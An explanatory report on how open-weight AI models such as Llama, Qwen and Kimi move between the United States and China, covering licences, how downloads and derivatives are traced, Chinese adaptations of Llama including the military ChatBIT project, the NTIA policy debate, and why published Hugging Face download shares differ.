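# How open-weight AI models move between the United States and China

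## What an open-weight release gives away, and how its use can be traced

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download, run and change. Most of the widely used ones come from companies in the United States and China. Meta, which makes Llama, is the best-known American maker, and the Chinese makers include Alibaba, which makes Qwen, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. Developers in either country can build on models released in the other. It is harder to establish how often they do so and who profits, because a company that publishes its weights can't see most of what happens to them afterward.

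### Weights, and what a downloader can do with them

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that determine what output it gives for a given input. The maker trains the model by feeding it an enormous quantity of text, cut into word fragments called tokens, and adjusting the weights until the model predicts that text well. The weights are then stored in a set of files. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, which take up 1.56 terabytes, according to *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026). About three quarters of the downloads tracked by *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) were of far smaller models, with fewer than 10 billion parameters.

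Makers distribute these files through model hubs, which are websites that store and describe models. The main hub is Hugging Face, run by an American company, and its Chinese counterpart is ModelScope. *modelDNA* (2026), a paper on tracing models' ancestry, counted 2.9 million model repositories on Hugging Face in July 2026.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains that once the weights are released, anyone with suitable machines can run the model without sending data to its maker, which matters to hospitals and banks. Anyone can also change the model for much less money than training a new one would cost. Fine-tuning, which companies also call post-training, continues the training on a smaller set of new data, such as legal contracts or text in a language the maker neglected.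 Quantising stores each weight at lower precision. A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it can run on much cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality.

A base model is the model a developer starts from, and a derivative is a model made by changing it. A developer who copies only Llama's published design and trains new weights from scratch has borrowed from Llama but has not made a derivative of it. Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, also does not make the first model a derivative of the second.

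An open-weight release cannot be reversed. The maker can take the files off a hub, but people who already have them can pass them on. The French company Mistral AI released Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. Fine-tuning can also remove the safeguards the maker built in.

### What stays with the maker

A developer that releases a model's weights usually keeps the training data and much of the code used to filter the data and run the training. It also keeps its computing power and staff. A company that builds on those weights therefore gets the current model but not the means to make the next one. If the developer stops publishing weights, the company has to find another base model or train its own.

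An open-weight model is not necessarily open-source. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the accepted definition of open-source software, has published a separate definition for AI, under which releasing the weights alone is not enough. The maker must also supply the complete training code and describe the data in enough detail that a skilled person could build a substantially equivalent system, though it may withhold data it cannot lawfully share. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* lists OLMo and Pythia, both from American non-profit laboratories, among the models that passed when volunteers tested the definition; Llama 2 and Mixtral failed.

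Makers have disclosed less about their training data over time. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) found that models with disclosed and available training data made up about 79% of Hugging Face downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025. Their figures cover image and speech models as well as language models, so part of the fall may come from a change in what people download.

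### What a licence can still require

A maker can attach conditions to the files, but many attach few. In 2025, a little over half of the downloads that Longpre and colleagues examined were of models under licences allowing open use, and nearly a third were of models with no documented licence.

Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) is stricter. It allows free use, modification and redistribution, but anyone who distributes the model or a product containing it must display "Built with Llama". A company with more than 700 million monthly users at the time of release needs Meta's permission, and every user must follow Meta's acceptable use policy. The name of any distributed model trained using Llama or its outputs must begin with "Llama".

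The licence in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository (2026) lets anyone copy, fine-tune and sell the model, but sets conditions for larger businesses. A business that sells access to language models, and whose group revenue exceeds $20 million over twelve months, must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must show the name "Kimi K3". Purely internal use is exempt from both conditions. According to the technology blog Interconnected, almost every cloud platform that resells models already exceeds the revenue threshold for a separate agreement. An American cloud company that offers K3 could therefore end up paying its Chinese maker, which a plain permissive licence would not require.

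A court might not uphold such terms, because the law has not settled whether anyone can hold copyright in weights. The maker would also have to discover the breach, and the evidence may be on a private server in another country.

### One invented model and the traces it leaves

Suppose Alibaba uploads a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters to Hugging Face. A volunteer downloads it, quantises it and uploads the smaller copy. An American software company downloads that copy, fine-tunes it on its own support tickets, and runs the result on servers rented from an American cloud provider. The company then offers the model to customers as its own assistant.

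The volunteer's download adds one to Alibaba's count. Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* page explains that the server counts every request for certain marker files, by default a small configuration file, rather than transfers of the weights themselves. An automatic test that checks for the model every night can therefore add a download every night. Longpre and colleagues cite OPT-125M, a small, old model that hardly anyone uses but that a popular program for running models fetches during its own tests. Using internal records, they counted one download per user per day, and in much of their analysis they also excluded downloads of models more than a year old.

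Download counts can also understate use. A company can download a model once and copy it to a thousand machines, cloud providers keep their own copies, and Hugging Face's figures exclude downloads from ModelScope. Lambert and Brand acknowledge all of this but argue that the broad trends hold because the other usage data they collected show the same trends. Their argument seems reasonable for a large shift over many months, but it gives much weaker support for an exact ratio between two countries, especially if Chinese users get their models from ModelScope.

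Alibaba itself learns little more than the public does about who uses its models. Hugging Face gives publishers daily totals that can count one person many times, and sells anonymised request logs to large customers as an extra.

The volunteer's upload can leave a second trace if the volunteer declares which model it was derived from. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a field, base_model, in which an uploader names the parent model. The site then labels the upload as a fine-tune, an adapter (a small add-on file of extra weights), a merge of several models or a quantised copy. The field is optional, and nobody checks it. *modelDNA* cites an earlier study by Horwitz and colleagues in which more than 60% of models on the hub had no documented parent.

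When the American company then downloads the quantised copy, the download counts toward the volunteer's page. Longpre and colleagues correct for this in some of their analyses with recursive attribution, which credits the download to the maker of the base model, here Alibaba. The correction is substantial because three groups that mostly repackage other people's models accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Lambert and Brand leave copies in the usual formats for home computers out of their tally of derivatives and require more than five downloads before they count one, so an upload included in one study can be missing from the other.

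The fine-tuning leaves no public trace because the company never uploads the result. If it had uploaded the model without naming the parent, outsiders could still have compared the weights. The method in *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) distinguished fine-tuned and quantised descendants from models trained independently or by distillation. But the method requires access to the weights, which the company keeps on a private server.

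Running the model on rented machines leaves no public record either. If the company instead bought access to Qwen through OpenRouter, an American service that passes requests on to many inference hosts (firms that run models on their own machines and sell the use of them), its use would appear in OpenRouter's logs. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025) draws on these logs, which record the model, the host and the number of tokens for each request. The researchers had no access to the text and located users by billing address. Researchers can use such logs to calculate a token share, the part of all processed text that went through a given model or a given country's models. The company's tokens would count as use of a Chinese model even if the host, the machines and the customer were all American.

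Researchers disagree about how well OpenRouter represents the wider market. Aubakirova and colleagues, some of whom work there, call it representative. Longpre and colleagues found its users and models too limited to be representative, with a tilt towards models that are not sold elsewhere. OpenRouter's data also doesn't cover the use of models that companies run themselves.

The last kind of trace appears only if someone writes about their work with a model. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million scientific articles for model names. Software then classified whether each ambiguous name referred to a model ("Solar" mostly means solar energy) and whether the authors had used the model or only mentioned it. The second classification agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time. After Dunivin removed passages in which authors only disclose help with writing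 or coding, 157,446 papers remained. Patent applications that name a model can also provide evidence of use, though an applicant may describe a use that never happens.

Public counts include the two downloads, and also the volunteer's upload if the volunteer declares the parent model. The fine-tuning and daily running of the model, from which the American company earns its money, are not recorded anywhere public. Public statistics therefore probably understate commercial use and overrepresent hobbyists, researchers and automated tests. Finding out which companies use a model depends on the companies admitting it or on somebody finding the model inside a product.

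### Who may gain

An open-weight release can benefit the rival country (China for an American maker, the United States for a Chinese one), third countries, or developers at home, meaning the maker's own engineers and the firms and researchers around it. One release can benefit all of them at once, because any number of people can download the same file. A Qwen model that saves an American company the cost of training can also run on a Korean ministry's own machines and serve as the base of a Hangzhou start-up's product. Hugging Face (2026) reports that people typically use models most in the region that produced them, though this home audience is easily forgotten in arguments about rivals.

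In any particular case, it helps to ask whose weights were used, who used them, what the user gained and what the maker got back. In the invented case, the weights were Alibaba's, and the users were a volunteer, an American company and its customers. The company gained a working model without paying to train one. Alibaba got a download or two and perhaps a link on the volunteer's page, but no money, data or improved weights. Terms like those of Kimi K3 would hardly change this, because the company sells a product that contains the model rather than access to the model. Other makers get more back, for instance when outsiders publish improvements that the maker can copy.

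In 2023 and 2024, the debate in Washington started from the premise that America led in open models and that the main risk of releasing them was therefore helping China. NTIA wrote in July 2024 that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other nations, including "countries of concern". Developers there could use American weights instead of paying to train their own models, and spend the savings on products or military uses, which would undercut American restrictions on chip exports. The agency also saw a benefit to the United States, because foreign developers who built on American models might use rivals' models less. It acknowledged that the size of the military risk was unknown.

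### Chronology

- 18 July 2023: Meta releases Llama 2. Fortune (2023) points out the clause that makes companies with more than 700 million monthly users ask for a licence, and reads it as a move to lock out rivals.
- 30 July 2024: NTIA (2024) recommends that the US government monitor open-weight models, without restricting them for now.
- September 2024: Alibaba releases Qwen 2.5, from which Lambert and Brand date the rise of Qwen as a base for other people's models.
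- January 2025: DeepSeek releases R1. Over the following year Chinese companies that had favoured closed models, Baidu among them, turn to open releases, as Hugging Face records.
- Late July 2025: Chinese models pass American ones in cumulative downloads, by Lambert and Brand's count.
- 27 July 2026: Moonshot AI publishes the weights of Kimi K3, eleven days after offering the model on its own platform.

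## Llama in China: American weights as a base for Chinese models, 2023 to 2025

Meta released the first Llama models in February 2023 for research and non-commercial use, and Llama 2 in July 2023 for commercial use as well. Chinese developers adopted both. Some started from Meta's weights, while others copied the design and trained their own weights. Press reports often described both groups as having "built on Llama", although the first group saved far more work than the second.

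### Teaching Llama Chinese

The first Llama models handled Chinese poorly. Their training text contained about 1.4 trillion tokens, most of them English. Their vocabulary, the list of text fragments they could process as single tokens, had 32,000 entries and covered fewer than a thousand Chinese characters. The models had to encode any other character as three or four separate bytes, which slowed them down and reduced how much Chinese text they could take in at once.

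In *Efficient and Effective Text Encoding for Chinese LLaMA and Alpaca*, Cui, Yang and Yao (2023) described an inexpensive way to make Llama encode Chinese text in fewer tokens. They built a Chinese vocabulary of 20,000 entries and merged it with Llama's, which gave 49,953 entries after they removed duplicates. Each entry needs a row of weights at the model's input and another at its output, so they added new rows after Meta's. A sample sentence of 28 characters then took 16 tokens instead of 35.

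Cui and colleagues then trained the enlarged model on 20 gigabytes of text, or 120 gigabytes for the "Plus" versions. To keep this affordable, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the existing weights and learns a small correction to them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, LoRA trains two thin matrices, B (d rows, r columns) and A (r rows, k columns), and the model computes with W + BA. This requires training only r(d + k) numbers instead of d × k. With r = 8, the value they used, a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix needs about 65,500 trained numbers instead of 16.8 million. Even including the vocabulary rows, which they trained in full, they adjusted only about 2% to 6% of each model's parameters, on at most 48 graphics processors.

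If the 120 gigabytes of text were nearly all Chinese, they came to very roughly 20 billion tokens, under 2% of the text Meta had used. After fine-tuning on several million instructions, some obtained from ChatGPT, the models scored competitively with models several times their size on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions. A small group had gained a usable Chinese model without paying for the original training. In return, Meta's engineers were free to study the models and training scripts the group published.

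### Yi-34B and the renamed tensors

Yi-34B was the best-known Chinese model of 2023 with a Llama connection. 01.AI, a Beijing start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, released it on 2 November. It soon led Hugging Face's ranking of open models, ahead of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, and Lee presented it as an alternative to Llama.

01.AI took its architecture, the design that sets which calculations a model performs and in what order, from Llama. *Yi* (2024), the company's technical report, acknowledges that the code builds on Meta's and lists 01.AI's modest changes to what was a standard design. One concerns attention, the step in which the model uses information from earlier text. Many "query heads" do this in parallel, using stored "keys" and "values", and sharing one set of keys and values among several heads saves memory. Llama 2 shared sets only in its largest model, but 01.AI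 did so in both of its model sizes, and Yi-34B's 56 query heads share eight sets. The company also adjusted how the model encodes the position of words, so that later training could increase the length of text it can process from 4,000 tokens to 200,000.

01.AI did the rest itself. It assembled and filtered 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text, built a vocabulary of 64,000 entries, and wrote software to spread the training over several clouds. For the chat version, its engineers checked all of the fine-tuning examples, fewer than 10,000, by hand. On its project page, *Building the Next Generation of Open-Source and Bilingual LLMs*, 01.AI states that it used none of Llama's weights and that the Yi models are therefore not derivatives. The company had an interest in saying this, but the model's dimensions support it. Yi-34B passes information between its layers in lists of 7,168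 numbers, a width that no Llama model of the time had, so Meta's matrices would not have fitted.

The dispute was about the names of tensors, the blocks in which a weight file stores its numbers. The program that loads the model finds each tensor by its name. According to TechNode (2023), a developer on Hugging Face noticed that Yi had exactly Llama's structure but that 01.AI had renamed two tensors, and asked the company to restore Llama's names. Richard Lin of 01.AI replied that the team had renamed them for its experiments and forgotten to change them back. He apologised, and the company denied intending to hide the model's origin, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*.

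Yi-34B needed only trivial changes to run as a Llama model. Its file history on Hugging Face includes an update labelled "compatible with Llama", and a user called chargoddard posted a copy, *Yi-34B-Llama*, with the tensors renamed so that ordinary Llama software could load it. Since renaming the tensors was enough, 01.AI clearly used Llama's architecture, but the names are not evidence of where the weights came from. Hartford, a developer who had raised the matter, told the South China Morning Post that models with the same architecture can have completely different training data, and that sharing architectures was normal.

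Three months later, the episode reached a much wider public through a New York Times article, *China's Rush to Dominate A.I. Comes With a Twist* (Mozur, Liu and Metz, 2024). The article opened with Yi to illustrate the claim that Chinese companies relied "almost entirely" on American systems. According to the article, 01.AI had built on Meta's technology, "training its system with new data", which a reader would naturally take to mean fine-tuning. Lee answered that his company had trained its model from scratch and that using open-source technology was standard practice.

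EleutherAI, a research group that releases open models, took Lee's side and called the article a misreading of the Hugging Face thread. It traced Llama 2's changes to the original 2017 Transformer design to papers by other researchers. Google researchers had published the activation function and the shared attention sets. The method for encoding word positions came from Zhuiyi Technology, a Chinese company, and Chinese academics working with Microsoft Research Asia were among those who proposed reordering the calculations. 01.AI could have read these papers even if Meta had never released any weights. EleutherAI has an interest in defending open release, but anyone can check its list against the papers, and the list fits 01.AI's account better than the Times's wording.

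EleutherAI also pointed out that Meta benefited, because outside programmers had written so much software for Llama's format that competitors lost users if they used a different one.

### How many Chinese models used Meta's weights

There were better examples of dependence than Yi. Jenny Xiao, an investor in AI companies, told Mozur and colleagues that models Chinese companies built from scratch "aren't very good", and that many firms therefore fine-tuned Western ones. In March 2024 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, visited the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and saw slides describing "a serious lack of self-sufficiency", because most domestic language models were built on Llama. The South China Morning Post, which reported the visit, noted that the slides carried the logo of Zhipu AI. Zhipu had built its own 100-billion-parameter model and stood to gain if the government favoured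 domestic models.

More than 200 Chinese language models were on the market by then. Neither the slides nor the Times article gives a count of how many contained Meta's weights, and "built on Llama" could include models like Yi. The National Bureau of Asian Research's *China's Generative AI Ecosystem in 2024* says more cautiously that some of the most dynamic Chinese AI companies were using models such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. The Times article names Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and a start-up linked to Tsinghua University as building models from scratch. Probably many of the smaller entrants fine-tuned Llama and the leading laboratories mostly did not, but a firm number would require comparing the models' weights, which nobody did at the time.

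### ChatBIT and the People's Liberation Army

In June 2024 six Chinese researchers described ChatBIT, a model for answering questions on military subjects. Two of them worked at institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), and the others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. They fine-tuned LLaMA-13B on about 100,000 dialogue records collected online (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition*). "Open-source intelligence" here means intelligence gathered from public material.

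The paper attracted little notice abroad until Pomfret and Pang (2024) reported it for Reuters on 1 November, in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama*. They identified the base model as "Llama 2 13B", released in February 2023. Meta did not release Llama 2 until July 2023, so the date, like the paper's wording, suggests that the base model was the first Llama. The PLA researchers had used a model that was over a year old when they published.

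Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a chatbot that American researchers had made by fine-tuning the same Llama model. They scored answers with BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words and short phrases an answer shares with a reference answer. ChatBIT scored 2.4 points higher on BLEU and between 1.6 and 3.2 points higher on three versions of ROUGE. These gains are small, and shared wording is a weak test of whether an answer is right. Reuters also mentioned rival models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. Vicuna's makers claimed that figure for Vicuna in general use, and beating Vicuna on military questions does not show that ChatBIT is close to GPT-4.

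Sunny Cheung, an analyst at the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute, was more impressed. *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) reports that ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory where Vicuna got it wrong, and calls ChatBIT apparently powerful. A couple of sample answers chosen by ChatBIT's developers are too little evidence for that judgement.

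Meta told Pomfret and Pang that any use by the PLA was unauthorised and broke its acceptable use policy, which forbids military applications. Meta had no practical way to stop such use, and Cheung calls the licence terms "paper tigers". Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, dismissed the 100,000 records as "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most models. The comparison is misleading because ChatBIT was built on Llama, which was already trained, and needed only enough new data to redirect it. 01.AI had made its chat model with a tenth as many examples. The small dataset limits how much new military knowledge ChatBIT could have learned, but it also shows that the adaptation took little effort.

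ChatBIT was one of several such projects. Cheung describes a paper from the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state defence conglomerate, in which Llama 2 chose the broad settings for jamming an enemy radar and a second program made the moment-to-moment adjustments. In simulation, the combination raised the score for successful jamming by about 25% to 31%. Researchers at Norinco, a sanctioned arms maker, tried Llama 2 as a controller for simulated troops, and police researchers studied using Llama to summarise incident reports. These were all research projects, and the ChatBIT paper does not specify whether anyone had put the model into service.

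The ChatBIT experiment was also not designed to measure what American weights were worth to the PLA. Both models in the comparison came from Llama, so the scores show what military dialogue added to Llama. Measuring what Llama added would have required fine-tuning a Chinese base model on the same records and comparing the two. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024), most of them from an institute of the state missile maker CASIC, soon published something close to the Chinese half of that test. In *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction*, they fine-tuned a model from the Chinese GLM family to extract names, relations and events from public material, and reported good results. By June 2025 Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defence industry were using both foreign models, including Meta's,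 and domestic ones from DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba. So Llama gave PLA researchers a convenient early start, but there is no good evidence that it gave them a capability they would otherwise have lacked for long.

### What Llama saved Chinese developers

Those who copied the weights saved the most money, and the amount can be roughly estimated from the computation used in training. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. Meta trained LLaMA-13B on about one trillion tokens, which required 6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion, or roughly 8 × 10²² operations. An Nvidia A100, the standard training chip of the period, would take about 140,000 hours to do this at half its rated speed, costing some $280,000 at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. For the largest Llama 2, with 70 billion parameters and about two trillion tokens, the cost would be around $3 million.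 Staff, data preparation and failed attempts would add a good deal to these figures. A university group could rarely have raised that much, but a defence ministry or a company the size of Alibaba could have paid it easily.

By the same rule, training Yi-34B took about 6 × 10²³ operations, eight times as many as LLaMA-13B, and 01.AI had to supply all of them itself. *Yi* also lists Alibaba's Qwen and China's Baichuan as following the same standard design. *How Chinese are Chinese Language Models* (2024) lists how much text several Chinese open models were trained on, including 2 trillion tokens for DeepSeek's and 2.6 trillion for XVERSE. These laboratories could take a tested design and compatibility with existing software from Llama, and 01.AI thanks the Llama community for reducing the work of building from scratch. Engineers who can run a training job of that size could also have implemented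 the design from published papers, so Llama probably saved them weeks or a few months of engineering time, though nobody has measured this.

The value of published know-how is even harder to estimate, and restricting weights would not have removed that knowledge. Meta's papers showed that a fairly small model can perform very well if it is trained on far more text than was then usual, and 01.AI took the same approach with Yi. But Meta, like most developers, did not release its training data or training code, and a competitor needed both. The paper *Yi* attributes the model's performance mainly to the quality of its data.

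Llama was probably most useful to Chinese developers in its first year. In early 2023, those without a large computing cluster had few good alternatives. By early 2024 they could download Yi, Qwen or DeepSeek, which handled Chinese well from the start. Even so, as late as January 2025 DeepSeek used Llama weights for some of the small models it released with R1.

### The argument over open release

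American critics of open release thought it was undoing US export controls. The controls restrict chip sales to limit the computation available in China, but anyone who downloads a model's weights gets the result of computation already done. According to ChinaTalk's summary, Sam Altman, whose company OpenAI sold access to closed models, favoured withholding technology from China but cooperating with it on catastrophic risks. Cheung, writing after ChatBIT, asked for stronger oversight of open models.

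Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, answered the critics in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that closing American models "will not work and will only disadvantage the US and its allies". He wrote that China was good at espionage, that a model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies were nowhere near secure enough to prevent a theft. In a passage quoted by TIME, he added that in a world of closed models, a few big companies and America's adversaries would have the leading models while start-ups and universities went without. William Hannas of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology also saw no way to keep China "out of the cookie jar", but his reason, he told Reuters, was that Chinese and American scientists worked together too closely.

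The point about theft is weaker than it looks, because a ministry that received a stolen model would probably not pass it on to every university and start-up in the country. Cui and colleagues and the ChatBIT team used weights that Meta had released, and open release clearly widened access within China. The better argument for Meta was that Chinese laboratories were training good models anyway, so closing Llama would have had less and less effect on anyone's access to good models.

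President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to study open-weight models through NTIA. NTIA asked for public comments in February 2024, received 332, and published its report in July. It assessed only marginal risk, meaning the risk that open weights add beyond that of closed models and other existing technology. It also excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which left out the smallest Llama that Cui and colleagues adapted, a model with 7 billion.

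NTIA shared the critics' worry about chips. Its *Geopolitical Considerations* cites the New York Times article that opened with Yi to support the claim that widely available weights would spare China the need to invest in semiconductors. Yi is a poor example, since 01.AI did all the computation itself and told the Times that it had stockpiled chips. ChatBIT would have been a better example, though on a much smaller scale. NTIA also quotes a comment from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, that leading Chinese laboratories had applied Llama's architecture and training process to their own models. A ban on releasing weights would only partly have prevented this, since much of the architecture was already in the research literature.

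NTIA's *Policy Approaches* sets out the case against restrictions. They would hinder research, including safety research, and might drive talent and investment to more permissive countries. Some commenters also held that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. Restrictions would achieve little if other countries able to build such models kept releasing them, as Chinese companies were already doing.

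NTIA concluded that there was not enough evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. Its *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* therefore advises the government to leave weights unrestricted "at this time" but keep the option of restricting them later. Officials were to collect and evaluate evidence and act if the risks grew. Among other things, they were to track how long open models took to match the abilities of the best closed ones. In remarks to the press carried by PBS, Alan Davidson, who headed the agency, called the report "a more balanced view" than the alarm of the year before.

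NTIA admits that under this plan, proof that a model is dangerous may arrive only after someone has released it. Since nobody can recall published weights, monitoring could at best inform the decision about the next model. The recommendation still seems right for models of Llama's standing in 2024, because Chinese developers had domestic substitutes or were close to having them. It would be harder to defend for an American model far ahead of anything China could train.

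A few days after the Reuters report on ChatBIT, Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was opening Llama to US agencies and contractors working on national security. Fortune (2024) called the timing awkward. In *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI and Strengthen Global Security*, Clegg (2024) presented the decision as a way to keep America ahead in AI. He expected one open standard to spread through the world's industry and finance, much as Android had spread through phones, and warned that the standard would be Chinese if America held back. The announcement did not affect the PLA researchers, who already had the model files.

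Meta's own commitment to open models wavered after that. In July 2025 Zuckerberg cited the risks of superintelligence and wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan 2025). In August 2026 Meta released another open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, small enough to run on a computer with a single graphics card. According to Reuters, Zuckerberg asked for lower American barriers to open-source AI when the model was released, so that American companies could compete better with Chinese rivals.

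## Downloads on Hugging Face: when Chinese models overtook American ones, and by how much

By the summer of 2025, Chinese open-weight models were getting more downloads on Hugging Face than American ones. Three counts of the site's data put the lead at 8% (Longpre and colleagues), 12% (Hugging Face) and 59% (Lambert and Brand). The counts cover different periods, but most of the difference comes from decisions about which models to include and how to count repeated downloads of the same file by one machine.

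### Three published counts

From August 2024 to August 2025, Chinese organisations' models led American ones in Hugging Face downloads for the first time, with 17.1% against 15.8%. These shares count only downloads of models released during that year. From June 2020 to August 2025, counting only downloads in each model's first year, the United States led with 27.5% against China's 6.3%. Longpre and colleagues calculated these shares from Hugging Face's internal logs, using 851,000 models with at least 200 downloads each. The logs cover language models, image generators, speech recognisers and embedding models, which turn a text or picture into a list of numbers so that software can compare it with others.

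China's lead of 1.3 points is small compared with the 57.6% of downloads that are not assigned to any country. Longpre and colleagues assign organisations to the country of their headquarters, but to protect privacy they assign no country to individuals. Individuals had 33.8% of downloads, and international or online groups had another 23.8%. Many of their uploads are copies or adaptations of models from elsewhere. Counting these uploads by the origin of their underlying weights could widen China's lead, or put the United States ahead if slightly more of them are based on American weights than on Chinese ones.

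Lambert and Brand tracked downloads of about 1,500 language models released since ChatGPT, excluding embedding models and image generators. They included repeat downloads by the same user. By their count, total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025, and by March 2026 they had reached 1.15 billion, compared with 723 million for American models. European models, which led when the series began in late 2023 thanks to Mistral, had 163 million. Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, now updates the comparison daily on a page announced in *Introducing our Artifacts Hub and Adoption Dashboard*.

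Chinese models probably overtook American ones in monthly downloads by the spring of 2025, before they led in cumulative downloads. In March, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. By the start of August, American models were 23 million behind, so Chinese models must have gained about 20 million more downloads a month in between. Lambert and Brand date the Chinese lead in quality to December 2024, when DeepSeek V3 passed the best American open model on Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which.

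The late July 2025 date is approximate because Lambert and Brand changed their method at that point. Their figures up to 10 July came from Hugging Face, covered the leading organisations, and were filtered to remove abnormal spikes. From August they added unfiltered counts from their own daily collection. Some of the steep growth after the crossover may come from this change. The change would explain the widening gap between the countries only if automatic downloads favoured Chinese models, which is possible because Alibaba publishes so many small ones.

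Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the Chinese lead. Qwen had 942 million of the 1.15 billion Chinese downloads, and Llama had 476 million of the 723 million American ones. Without these two families, American models would be ahead, by 247 million to 208 million.

Hugging Face reported in March 2026 that Chinese models had 41% of downloads over the past year. According to daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race*, a short summary of press coverage, the period was February 2025 to February 2026 and the American share was 36.5%. Hugging Face did not explain how it had counted. The two national shares add up to 77.5%, but Hugging Face's report also attributes about half of all downloads over four years to individuals and groups without a home country. The 41% must therefore cover a narrower set of downloads or treat copies differently. Hugging Face's *One Year Since the "DeepSeek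 Moment"* (2026), posted two months earlier, makes a similar comparison for models less than a year old, so the 41% probably covers only such models too.

Hugging Face also wrote that China had passed the United States in "overall downloads". This probably refers to new models. It can hardly mean all downloads since the site began, because Longpre and colleagues found an American lead over five years. Clément Delangue, the company's chief executive, later gave CNBC the same 41% as China's share over the past year, although the figure originally described an earlier period, as The Next Web's *American models broke into Hugging Face* reports.

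### One model under each rule

Suppose Alibaba released a small Qwen model three months ago. Over 30 days, 200 people each download it once from Alibaba's page. A software company's test server also downloads it 50 times a day, adding 1,500 downloads. Another 300 people download a compressed copy from the LM Studio community, which repackages models for a program that runs them on home computers.

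Hugging Face's public counter shows 1,700 downloads on Alibaba's page and 300 on LM Studio's. Lambert and Brand would credit China with the 1,700. They do not track LM Studio's copy, so they would not credit its 300 downloads to any country. Their old filter would not have changed the result, because it flagged days when a model's downloads were far above their usual range, and a server that makes 50 requests every day is part of that range. If the server had made all 1,500 requests on a single day, the filter would probably have removed them.

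Longpre and colleagues would count the server once a day, so its 1,500 downloads become 30. With the 200 people's downloads, China gets 230. The 300 downloads of the copy go to the international and online category. Under recursive attribution, they go to Alibaba instead, and China gets 530. The 17.1% evidently comes from counting without recursive attribution, because the top developer in the same ranking, with 16.4%, is the LM Studio community, which trains no base models. Longpre and colleagues use recursive attribution in their charts of how shares changed over the years.

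| Count | Models included | Repeat downloads | Copies by other uploaders | China's total in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues, ranking | All kinds, under a year old | One per user per day | Count for the uploader | 230 |
| Longpre and colleagues, recursive attribution | All kinds, under a year old | One per user per day | Count for the base model's maker | 530 |
| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models of any age | All count | Left out | 1,700 |
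| Hugging Face, 41% | Probably under a year old | Not stated | Not stated | Between 230 and 2,000 |

Longpre and colleagues stop counting a model's downloads when it is a year old, while Lambert and Brand keep counting them. The age limit excludes many automatic downloads, but also real use of older models. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) noted in *Chinese developers account for over 45% of top open-model public downloads* that Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, both from 2024, had more than 500 million downloads in 2025, even excluding downloads after each model's first year.

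### The figures of 44.2% and 27.9%

The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* reports a much larger lead for 2025, with China at 44.2% of downloads and the United States at 27.9%. It attributes the data to the study by Longpre and colleagues, but the figures come from the online dashboard that the researchers published with the paper, not from the paper itself. The dashboard was set to show 2025 downloads of models in their first year. In the ranking that The Decoder reproduces, China has 2.7 billion downloads, the United States 1.7 billion and individual users 851 million. Praas and colleagues read the same dashboard in December 2025 and put the Chinese share at over 45%. The small difference may come from checking the dashboard on different dates.

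The dashboard uses Hugging Face's public counts, which include repeat downloads. Longpre and colleagues warn in a footnote that these counts are less precise than the internal logs behind the paper. The dashboard's shares imply about 6.1 billion downloads in 2025 for new models alone, whereas the paper found 2.2 billion over five years for models of all ages, so repeats must make up most of the dashboard's total. Some repeats come from automated systems, and Praas and colleagues add that some users download a model many times to raise its count.

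China leads by 16 percentage points on the dashboard and by about one point in the paper. Repeat downloads probably explain most of the difference. Timing also contributes, because the dashboard figure covers all of 2025 and Chinese models were still gaining in the autumn, after the paper's data end. The dashboard's 44.2% measures traffic to the site, so the paper gives the better estimate of how many separate users chose models from each country's organisations, though only up to August 2025.

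Press reports have mixed the two. The Decoder's article sets the 44% beside the paper's finding that DeepSeek and Qwen had 14% of downloads, as if both came from the same count. Another Decoder article, *China captured the global lead in open weight AI development during 2025*, presents the 17.1% and 15.8% as shares of all downloads, though they cover only models under a year old.

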